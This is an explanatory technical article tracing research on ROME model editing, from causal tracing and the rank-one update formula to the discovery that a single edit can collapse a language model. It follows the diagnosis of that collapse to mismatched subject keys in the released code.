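# The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing: how a single ROME edit can collapse a language model

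## How ROME edits a fact, and what its success was taken to show

Editing a single fact in a language model can leave the model unable to write coherent text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME, a leading editing method, to insert the statement that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The edited model then scored close to random guessing on three standard tests.

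Model editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining it. Models go out of date and their training data contains errors, but retraining a large model to correct a single fact is far too expensive. Fine-tuning, a little further training on the corrected statement, tends to damage other things the model has learned. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) came out of an attempt to understand how models store knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where in the network a fact seemed to be stored, then changed the weights there. Researchers now call this family of methods locate-then-edit. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a research instrument and said they did not intend it for large-scale practical use.

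### Facts as keys and values

Model-editing researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). They test it by prompting the model with the subject and relation, "The Space Needle is in downtown", and measuring the probability the model gives to "Seattle" as the next word. An edit replaces the object with a new one, written o*, such as Paris.

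A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token, called its hidden state, through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 layers. Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state, one from attention and one from an MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP works on each token separately, multiplying its vector by one weight matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

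Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that this arrangement works as a memory, with each neuron in the middle of the layer acting as one cell. The neuron's incoming weights form a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights form a value, which makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, such as passages that end in a time range. The evidence for the values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's strongest passage only about 3.5% of the time, though this was still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

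ROME keeps the terms "key" and "value" but applies them to a whole layer instead of a single neuron. Meng and colleagues treat the entire vector that leaves the nonlinearity as the key, k, and the second matrix, W, as a linear map that turns it into a value, so Wk = v. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two views and points out that a layer has infinitely many keys on the per-layer view. On this view, a fact isn't stored in any particular neuron. Changing it means changing what W does to one input direction, which is done by adding a rank-one matrix, a column vector multiplied by a row vector.

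### Causal tracing

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran each prompt through the model under three conditions.

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. This obscures the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
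3. In the restored run they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value, and let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" climbs back, that state carried information that mattered.

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of how much each hidden state contributes to the answer. The total effect is the drop in probability from the clean run to the corrupted run, and the indirect effect of a state is the rise that comes from restoring it. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token (the fragment "le" in "Space Needle"), raised the probability by 8.7 points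 on average, almost half of the loss. The discovery was this early site, in the middle of the name-reading stage. States near the very end of the computation also had large effects, but this was expected because the model is about to output its answer there.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP contributions, or only the attention contributions. Restoring one MLP layer at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP layers recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention recovered 1.6. Because they restored ten layers at once, the result implicates a range of layers but cannot single out one of them.

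The average pattern has held up. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the tracing on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same early MLP site at the subject's last token. Results for individual facts vary more. Meng and colleagues noticed that the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". When Benz and colleagues reworded prompts about the same fact, the tracing pointed to layer 18 or 14 for the Space Needle and layer 12, 16 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower, depending on the wording.

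Meng and colleagues hypothesized from the averages that when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, the middle MLP layers look up properties of that subject and add them to the hidden state, and that attention in higher layers later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

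### The edit itself

ROME changes the weight matrix W in one MLP layer, which is layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. It needs a key vector for the subject and a value vector for the new fact.

**The key.** The vector at the subject's last token shifts with whatever text comes before it. To get a key that stands for the subject in any context, ROME puts short random texts x₁, …, x_N in front of the subject s, records the vector that enters W each time, and takes the mean:

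k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Meng and colleagues used twenty such prefixes, ten of them five tokens long and ten of them ten tokens long. The averaged result is the prefixed key, while the unprefixed key is computed from the subject alone. Leaving out the prefixes lowered their overall benchmark score only from 89.2 to 86.1, so the averaging looked like a minor detail.

ROME finds the new value, v*, by optimisation, with all the weights frozen. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a free vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. The loss is the negative log-probability of o* after the prompt, averaged over the random prefixes, plus a penalty on any change in the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a". The penalty is meant to ensure that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its city. The final z is used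 as v*.

**The insertion.** What remains is algebra. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the layer already handles, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best linear map from K to V, the one that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error, ‖ŴK − V‖², subject to the constraint Ŵk = v*. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint, the condition becomes

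ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Now subtract the condition for W from the condition for Ŵ. The term VKᵀ drops out. Writing C for KKᵀ and Δ for Ŵ − W leaves ΔC = Λkᵀ, and because C is symmetric, Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint fixes Λ: since Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk must equal v*, Λ is (v* − Wk) divided by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. So the update matrix is

Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The column vector v* − Wk is the difference between the layer's desired and current outputs for the subject. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs the edit affects. C is the uncentred covariance of the layer's keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 key vectors taken from Wikipedia text. Using its inverse reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The denominator is a number that scales the whole update, and it is always positive when the same k is used throughout.

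When Δ is multiplied by k, the product (C⁻¹k)ᵀk cancels from the numerator and denominator. This leaves Δk = v* − Wk, so (W + Δ)k = v* exactly, as intended. For any other input q, the layer's output changes by v* − Wk scaled by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). If this factor is small, the output hardly changes. These results require the same k in all four places where it occurs in the formula for Δ, and researchers later traced the one-edit collapse to code that broke this condition.

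### What the scores measured

To test the edits Meng and colleagues built COUNTERFACT, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. Three measures from that work became standard.

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the edit's own prompt.
- **Generalization** is the same comparison on paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Locality**, which Meng and colleagues call specificity, uses prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other places in Seattle. The true object should still be more probable than the new one.

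On 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL, the methods scored as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a helper network predicts the change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

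The competing editing methods either failed to carry the edit over to paraphrases or also changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. ROME avoided both problems, and its locality score was less than three points below the unedited model's.

"Generalization" here has a narrow meaning. An early forum critique, *But is it really in Rome?*, showed that GPT-2 still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower" after an edit moved the tower to Rome. An edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos worked when the prompt used his name but failed when it called him "the founder of Amazon".

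More importantly, none of the three measures tests general ability. Each compares the probabilities of two candidate answers, on short prompts about the edited subject or its neighbours. A model can still rank Seattle above Paris even if it can't finish a paragraph. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that such a comparison detects only a shift towards one particular wrong answer, so the score can stay high while the model's behaviour changes a lot. Yang and colleagues report a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL that reassigned Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect locality score of 1 but got 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense on which guessing gives 50%. After an edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, locality was 0 but the PIQA score was 70.8%, the same as before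 the edit.

Meng and colleagues measured the fluency of text generated by edited models, but their measure penalises repetition, so it can miss gibberish that isn't repetitive. Averages over thousands of edits would also hide a few severe failures. One early hint of trouble came from 15 volunteers who compared generated texts and found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from constrained fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this loss, which their automatic measures had missed.

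### From successful edits to a claim about storage

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts as key-value pairs. If they do, writing a new pair into one of these layers should change the fact across wordings and leave other facts alone. On the project's web page, they describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it. They tried the edit at different layers and token positions. It worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, inside the region that tracing had highlighted. When they instead edited attention near the end of the computation, the models gave the new answer to the original prompt but failed on paraphrases. They concluded that they had an accurate picture of where and how a model stores facts.

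That argument compares averages with averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. If tracing reveals where a model stores a particular fact, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that trace strongly to that layer than for facts that trace elsewhere. They edited each of 652 COUNTERFACT facts that GPT-J completed correctly, separately at nine layers from the first to the last. For each edit they computed a rewrite score, the gain in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain, and compared it with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

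At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so its results may leave little variation for tracing effects to explain. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by testing four editing methods on five versions of the task, which included erasing a true fact, strengthening it, and forcing the true answer out of the same noisy input that tracing uses. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average. That left much of the variance for another predictor to explain, but tracing effects explained at most a further 3.2%.

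Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped to reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average. They explain the mismatch by arguing that information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it undercuts the inference from editing to storage. If an edit succeeds at layers where the fact is not stored, its success at layer 6 cannot show that the fact was stored there.

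*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates a mechanism with a toy network of three hidden units. The first carries the input to the output. The second varies with the input but connects to nothing, and the third connects to the output but is always zero. Changing the other two units together, along one direction, has exactly the same effect on the output as changing the first. An intervention can therefore control behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use, and a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to such an intervention.

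Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later found the same weakness outside factual knowledge. They selected 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness and searched for the best edit to those heads. This edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the full model, but the best edit to 16 randomly chosen heads often did too. They studied truthfulness and attention heads, so their result applies to ROME only by analogy.

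## Early 2024: one edit collapses a model, and perplexity detects it

The dispute over where a model stores its facts relied on edits that everyone counted as successes. In February 2024, Yang and colleagues examined what else those edits do to a model. In a pilot on GPT-J, they made one ROME edit, tested the result, restored the original weights, and repeated this across COUNTERFACT. Benchmarking some 20,000 edited models would have taken far too long, so they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, as a quick sign of damage.

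At each token in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The average inside the brackets is the same loss that developers minimise when they train the model, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Unedited GPT-J has a perplexity of about 50 on the test sentences, or 3.9 nats per token, which means that it gives the correct next token a probability of one in fifty on (geometric) average. A perplexity of 1,000 is 6.9 nats, or a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always spread its probability evenly over GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The worst GPT-J model produced by a single ROME edit had a perplexity of 184,391, which is worse than that even spread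 and is only possible if the model puts most of its probability on wrong tokens.

In the pilot, a few edits produced models with perplexities in the tens of thousands. Yang and colleagues tested the 30 worst models on PIQA, on Hellaswag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings to a passage, and on LAMBADA, which asks for a passage's last word without offering options. Average accuracy fell from 75.4% to 53.3% on PIQA, from 49.5% to 25.9% on Hellaswag, and from 61.4% to 0.01% on LAMBADA. Guessing gives 50% on PIQA, 25% on Hellaswag, and 0% on LAMBADA. The edit about Musk and Twitter came from this pilot.

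### Checking perplexity against benchmark scores

The pilot covered only extreme rises in perplexity. Before relying on the measure, Yang and colleagues had to check whether moderate rises also go with moderate damage.

The researchers first assembled ME-PPL, a standard text for measuring perplexity. It contains 10,000 English sentences, averaging about 23 words each, drawn from seven collections in roughly the proportions that developers use for training. Half the sentences come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and a quarter from C4, another web collection. The rest come from Wikipedia, news, books and other sources. There are also smaller versions of 1,000 and 50 sentences. Perplexity tracked benchmark scores about equally well at all three sizes, so the 50-sentence version can be used to check every edit, which would be less practical with a larger text.

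Next they produced 23 versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each model, twenty versions had perplexities spread roughly evenly between the original model's value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They used whatever editing method produced the perplexity they needed. One ROME edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to 9,613, for example, while 18 successive edits by constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 97. They tested every version on the three benchmarks from the pilot, and tested the Llama2 versions on three harder ones as well: Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that require exact answers; SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test; and four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

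The comparison used Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A magnitude of 1 means that ranking the models by perplexity gives exactly the order of their benchmark scores, worst to best. On PIQA, Hellaswag and LAMBADA, the values were between 0.88 and 0.97 for GPT-2 XL, between 0.87 and 0.96 for GPT-J, and between 0.85 and 1.00 for Llama2-7b. Among the harder tests, the value was 0.90 for the MMLU subset but only 0.59 and 0.72 for the two question-answering tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the low values to scores on those tasks falling early to the level of guessing. Once scores reach that level, they stop falling even if perplexity keeps rising.

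So perplexity ranks damaged models well, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much ability a model has lost at a given perplexity. Results on the two question-answering tasks suggest that some abilities disappear while perplexity is still fairly low.

The existing measures did worse. For the Motion and Vanderbilt edits, where locality was misleading, Yang and colleagues also computed fluency and consistency, a third measure from the original ROME work that scores how similar the model's text is to a reference text. Higher scores are better for both.

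| Edit | Locality | Consistency | Fluency | Perplexity | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 69.1 | 612.3 | 6,274.7 | 54.6 |
| Vanderbilt: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 43.7 | 642.7 | 68.4 | 70.8 |

The broken model also scored higher on consistency. It scored lower on fluency, as it should, but only by about 5%, whereas its perplexity was more than 90 times higher. Two hand-picked edits are too few to establish how often these measures are misleading, but they are enough to rule out locality as a safety check.

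Independent evidence shows that fluency scores can fail to distinguish incoherent text from coherent text. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared passages written by edited GPT-2 XL models. One passage, a string of stray commas, "and"s and fragments about Syrian aid, received the same fluency score as a grammatical passage about the languages people speak, and a higher score than a coherent description of a mountain path.

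### How often a single edit collapses a model

For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested four editing methods on the three models and two datasets (24 combinations), making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The methods were ROME, constrained fine-tuning, MEND, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several MLP layers. The second dataset, ZsRE, supplied 10,000 question-answering facts. The researchers measured perplexity on the 50-sentence text and counted any value above 1,000 as a collapse.

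ROME edits on COUNTERFACT collapsed all three models. Out of 21,919 edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL (about 0.35%), 85 collapsed GPT-J (about 0.39%) and 21 collapsed Llama2-7b (about 0.10%). On ZsRE, ROME produced no anomalies in GPT-J.

For each model they then ran the benchmarks on the edited version with the highest perplexity (scores in per cent):

| Model | PIQA | Hellaswag | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
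|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | – |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 70.8 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | 52.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J, original | 75.4 | 49.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, one edit | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 184,391 |
| Llama2-7b, original | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama2-7b, one edit | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 7,751 |

Llama2-7b's perplexity rose far less than the other models', to 7,751. That is still better than the 32,000 it would get by guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary, but its benchmark scores were at chance.

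Failures this rare hardly show in an average. At a rate of 0.35%, about 26 of the 7,500 edits in Meng and colleagues' evaluation would have collapsed GPT-2 XL, too few to move a success rate by even half a percentage point. But the average is the wrong statistic for anyone who wants to use an edited model, because a one-in-285 chance of losing the whole model is a large risk to take to correct one fact.

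The collapses were also far from random. Yang and colleagues pooled them into a dataset called HardCF, which contains 107 distinct edits. Since GPT-2 XL and GPT-J account for 162 collapses between them, at least 55 of the edits must have broken both models. The subjects in these cases are mostly single common words at the very start of the prompt:

- "France is a part of the", changed to FIFA
- "Minecraft, created by", changed from Microsoft to IBM
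- "Xbox is a product of", changed to Dodge

In the Llama2-7b cases, by contrast, the subjects are usually names of people or companies that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", "Joe Garagiola Sr." and "Bandai Co., Ltd."

The content of the edits seems to matter much less. Changing the music that "Call Cobbs, Jr." performs from jazz to fantasy collapsed Llama2-7b, but Yang and colleagues list changing what Jon Larsen plays from jazz to opera as a harmless edit. The relation and the original answer are nearly the same in both edits, but only "Call Cobbs, Jr." ends in a full stop. If absurd new facts caused the collapse, the full stop should make no difference.

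To look for an explanation, Yang and colleagues compared the weights of the edited layer in the worst Llama2-7b model with those in a randomly chosen stable one, whose perplexity was unchanged at 37.25. The collapsed model's weights had moved much further from their original values. The comparison covers only two edits. It shows that the update matrix was too large but not why, which they left to later work.

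### Hard edits in sequence, and damage below the threshold

People who edit models in practice will want to correct more than one fact, so Yang and colleagues also made edits one after another on the same model. They ran one sequence of the 107 HardCF edits and another of 107 ordinary COUNTERFACT edits, using each of the four methods on each of the three models.

On the hard edits, nearly every combination of editing method and model led to collapse in fewer than 60 steps. There were two exceptions. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 72.9, but only 23 of its 107 edits took effect. Constrained fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 269, which is below the cut-off for collapse but more than five times the original value. Mistral-7b, a fourth model, behaved much like the other three.

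The ordinary edits separated the methods. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND did about as badly on them as on the hard ones. ROME and MEMIT broke down only on the hard edits, as the results for Llama2-7b show (scores in per cent):

| Llama2-7b after 107 edits | Perplexity | PIQA | MMLU subset | LAMBADA | Natural Questions | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37.3 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
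| ROME, ordinary | 37.5 | 78.0 | 36.8 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| MEMIT, ordinary | 99.8 | 70.7 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| ROME, hard | 1.19×10¹¹ | 54.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, hard | 6.85×10⁴ | 52.6 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ROME's failure on the hard sequence was almost guaranteed, because HardCF contains only edits with which ROME had already collapsed at least one of the models, and 21 of them had individually collapsed Llama2-7b. MEMIT's failure is more informative because nobody chose the edits for their effect on MEMIT. Whatever makes these subjects dangerous for ROME evidently also affects MEMIT, its closest relative, while fine-tuning and MEND do no worse on them than on other subjects. On the ordinary sequence, the model had lost almost nothing after 107 ROME edits, which suggests that the one-edit collapses come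 from a specific fault rather than being extreme cases of gradual damage.

The row for MEMIT on ordinary edits shows the weakness of a fixed perplexity threshold. Yang and colleagues describe ROME and MEMIT as preserving the model's abilities on these edits, which is fair for ROME but not for MEMIT. With MEMIT, the model's score on Natural Questions fell from 18.6% to 1.2%, and its score on the MMLU subset dropped most of the way to chance. Its perplexity was 99.8, a tenth of the collapse threshold of 1,000. A monitor using that threshold would not have flagged the model, even though it could answer almost no factual questions, the ability that editing is supposed to improve.

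A rise in perplexity from 37.3 to 99.8 is about one extra nat of loss per token, which anyone comparing the edited model with the original would have noticed. A relative threshold therefore makes more sense than an absolute one. The cut-off of 1,000 is about 15 times the starting perplexity of GPT-2 XL but 27 times that of Llama2-7b, so the stronger model can deteriorate further before it counts as collapsed. Yang and colleagues propose perplexity only as a way to catch drastic changes, and it works for that. But their counts of 77, 85 and 21 leave out any single edit that seriously damaged a model without collapsing it.

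### HardEdit

If short, common subjects make an edit dangerous, it should be possible to write new dangerous edits on purpose. To do this, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples of 30 hard cases and subjects from a list of about 400 well-known single words, such as "Newton", "Titanic" and "Singapore", and asked it for false statements about those subjects. Removing duplicates left 1,392 candidates. They tested each one on GPT-2 XL with a single ROME edit and collected the 469 that pushed perplexity above 1,000 into a dataset called HardEdit. One edit in the dataset changes the founder of Tesla to Gates, which raised perplexity to 7,587, and another makes France famous for the Pyramids, which raised it to 10,935.

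Before filtering, about 34% of the candidates collapsed GPT-2 XL, nearly a hundred times the rate for COUNTERFACT as a whole. This is good evidence that the pattern is real. The pattern is incomplete, though, because the other two-thirds of the candidates also fit it and did not collapse the model.

Because HardEdit was filtered to include only edits that break GPT-2 XL under ROME, it can't be used to estimate how often ROME fails. It is a stress test for new methods. Applying its edits in sequence damaged nearly every combination of method and model that Yang and colleagues tried. With constrained fine-tuning, GPT-J's perplexity reached 2,109, while it had stayed below the threshold on HardCF. However, the HardEdit sequence was more than four times as long. MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity to a peak of 545, but only six of its 469 edits (about 1.3%) worked.

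### Who found it first

Gupta and colleagues reported single-edit collapse in January 2024, a month before Yang and colleagues presented it as previously unknown. The first version of Gupta and colleagues' paper lists the discovery of "disabling edits" among its contributions and defines them as single edits that make a model lose all function.

They came across the problem while studying long runs of edits. They took three random sets of 1,000 COUNTERFACT facts and used ROME to insert them into GPT-2 XL one after another. Besides declining slowly, the model failed abruptly, after roughly 100 to 800 edits in these sets and after as few as ten in others. New edits stopped working reliably, the model lost nearly all of the earlier ones, and it could no longer classify the sentiment of film reviews or recognise paraphrases. At the same moment, the distance between the edited layer's weights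 and their original values rose sharply.

A single edit was enough to cause these failures, without accumulated damage from earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues took the edits at which the failures occurred and made each of them first, on an unedited model. The model still broke, and its weights moved about as far as they had in the middle of the sequence. Yang and colleagues later found that one COUNTERFACT edit in 285 collapses GPT-2 XL. This fits well with the earlier result, since at that rate a random sequence should usually include such an edit within the first few hundred.

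Yang and colleagues cited the January paper as evidence that large numbers of edits harm a model's general abilities. They distinguished their own work as a study of collapse after few edits, which overlooks the fresh-copy test. Gupta and colleagues deserve the credit for discovering that a single ROME edit can disable a model, but the first version of their paper covered only GPT-2 XL and did not estimate how common such edits are. Yang and colleagues measured the rates, showed that the problem affects three models, identified the kinds of subject involved and found a way to detect the damage that takes little computation.

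Gupta and colleagues also concluded that disabling edits disprove the hypothesis behind ROME, that one can edit a model's knowledge by changing a single layer. In support, they found that MEMIT, which changes several layers, did not have the same weakness, because an edit that had broken a model late in a MEMIT sequence did no such damage when they made it first. But more than 99% of single-layer ROME edits don't collapse the model, and a fault in how ROME computes its update would produce the same rare failures even if editing one layer were sound. By June 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had found evidence for such a fault. In *The Fall of ROME*, they traced the collapse in part to inconsistent handling of the subject's key.

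## March to September 2024: the cause traced to mismatched keys in the code

In *Rebuilding ROME* (March 2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made 5,000 single edits to GPT-J. For each edit, they recorded the size of the update matrix and the entropy of the text the edited model wrote, which is low when a model keeps repeating one word. The edits fell into two clusters, one with far larger updates than the other. After a long study of ROME's objective, they concluded that nothing in the published formula explained why a single edit should wreck a model. They then examined the released code and found that it used two different keys for the same subject. Yang and colleagues found the discrepancy independently and described it in *The Fall of ROME* that June.

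### Two keys in one formula

The key occurs four times in ROME's formula for the update matrix, and the code computes the parts in two steps. The first step computes the prefixed key, k̄, and from it the row vector (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ. The second step runs the bare prompt through the model, takes the unprefixed key, kᵘ, and uses it for both the layer's current output and the denominator. The code therefore adds this matrix to the weights:

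Δ = (v* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

If the two keys point in different directions, the denominator can be close to zero or even negative. For most subjects the keys are similar, so the mistake does little harm.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens when they are not. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let k̄ = (3, 0) and kᵘ = (0.01, 2). Write r for v* − Wkᵘ, the change that the edit should make to the layer's output. If the code used k̄ everywhere, the denominator would be 3 × 3 = 9. With the mixed keys it is 3 × 0.01 + 0 × 2 = 0.03. For any input q, the edit changes the layer's output by r multiplied by k̄ᵀq / 0.03:

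- At q = kᵘ the factor is 0.03 / 0.03 = 1, so the layer returns exactly v*.
- At q = (3, 0), an ordinary key, the factor is 9 / 0.03 = 300.
- At q = (0.1, 2), which barely overlaps with k̄, the factor is still 0.3 / 0.03 = 10.

An edit can therefore pass the efficacy test and still wreck the model. The test uses the bare prompt, where the subject's key is kᵘ and the layer's output is exactly right. Later words in the prompt pass through the damaged matrix, but the test only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. Most of the damage is in other text, which the test doesn't cover.

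Yang and colleagues measured the numerator and denominator of the fraction for the HardCF edits, which collapse at least one model, and for 1,000 other COUNTERFACT edits. The table gives the average absolute value of the denominator and the average size of the numerator, which is a matrix.

| Model | Denominator, collapsing edits | Denominator, ordinary edits | Numerator, collapsing edits | Numerator, ordinary edits |
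|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 9.60 | 168.6 | 79.9 |
| GPT-J | 0.04 | 12.78 | 140.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.01 | 2.63 | 4.6 | 16.5 |

The denominators of the collapsing edits are roughly 240 to 320 times smaller. The numerators differ much less, and in Llama2-7b the difference is in the opposite direction. So the small denominators account for the oversized weight changes that Yang and colleagues had noticed in February.

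To confirm the cause, they replaced kᵘ with k̄ throughout the code and called the result C-ROME, for "consistent". Among the collapsing edits, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 70.7 in GPT-2 XL, from 25,909 to 51.8 in GPT-J, and from 10,575 to 33.2 in Llama2-7b, all within three points of the unedited models. The figures before the change differ from the February maxima, and a separate experiment in *The Fall of ROME* has a maximum of 179,186 for GPT-2 XL. Perplexities are therefore not comparable across experiments, but the drop within this one is clear.

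In January, Gupta and colleagues had argued that disabling edits disprove single-layer editing. C-ROME's stability also refutes that argument, because C-ROME still edits a single layer. *Rebuilding ROME* attributes the disabling edits to the implementation instead.

### Why only some subjects trigger the fault

The code mixes the two keys in every edit, yet very few edits collapse GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. In nearly all of those that do, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The few exceptions, such as "Jackson Jackson", are in GPT-J. In "France is a part of the", the unprefixed key comes from the first token the model reads, whereas every prefix puts other text before "France". In "The Space Needle is in downtown", other tokens come before the subject's last token even without a prefix, so the two keys are much more alike.

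The condition requires a single token, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words into several. This may partly explain why two-thirds of the single-word candidates for HardEdit did no harm.

Yang and colleagues checked whether first tokens are unusual. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of the first tokens in ordinary prompts had the same odd distribution as the keys in the collapsing edits. Putting random text in front of the collapsing prompts moved their keys back among the normal ones. The team judged both results from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and can distort distances, but they also measured the spread of the keys directly. In the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lay an average distance of 0.578 from their mean, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The two groups are about equally spread out up to layer 8, after which the first-token keys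 rapidly bunch together. GPT-J has the same pattern.

The most convincing test used Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b. Their tokenizers put a special start marker before every text, so a subject is never the first token. The edits that collapsed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J did not collapse these models, but all three collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the marker.

One possible reason for the anomaly is the position embedding, the signal that gives a model each token's place in the text. Yang and colleagues gave opening subjects the embedding of the second position, and in ordinary edits whose subject was the second token, they gave it the embedding of the first. These are the average perplexities after editing, with Llama2-7b's start marker removed:

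| Model | Subject first, unchanged | Subject first, second position's embedding | Subject second, unchanged | Subject second, first position's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19,878 | 1,398 | 68.8 | 39,715 |
| GPT-J | 28,835 | 26,978 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama2-7b | 67,437 | 72,693 | 33.3 | 2,105 |

In GPT-2 XL, the position embedding accounts for much of the effect, though even the lowest perplexity after the swap was 1,008, still above the threshold for collapse. In GPT-J, the swap makes almost no difference in either direction, so something else about being the first token must matter.

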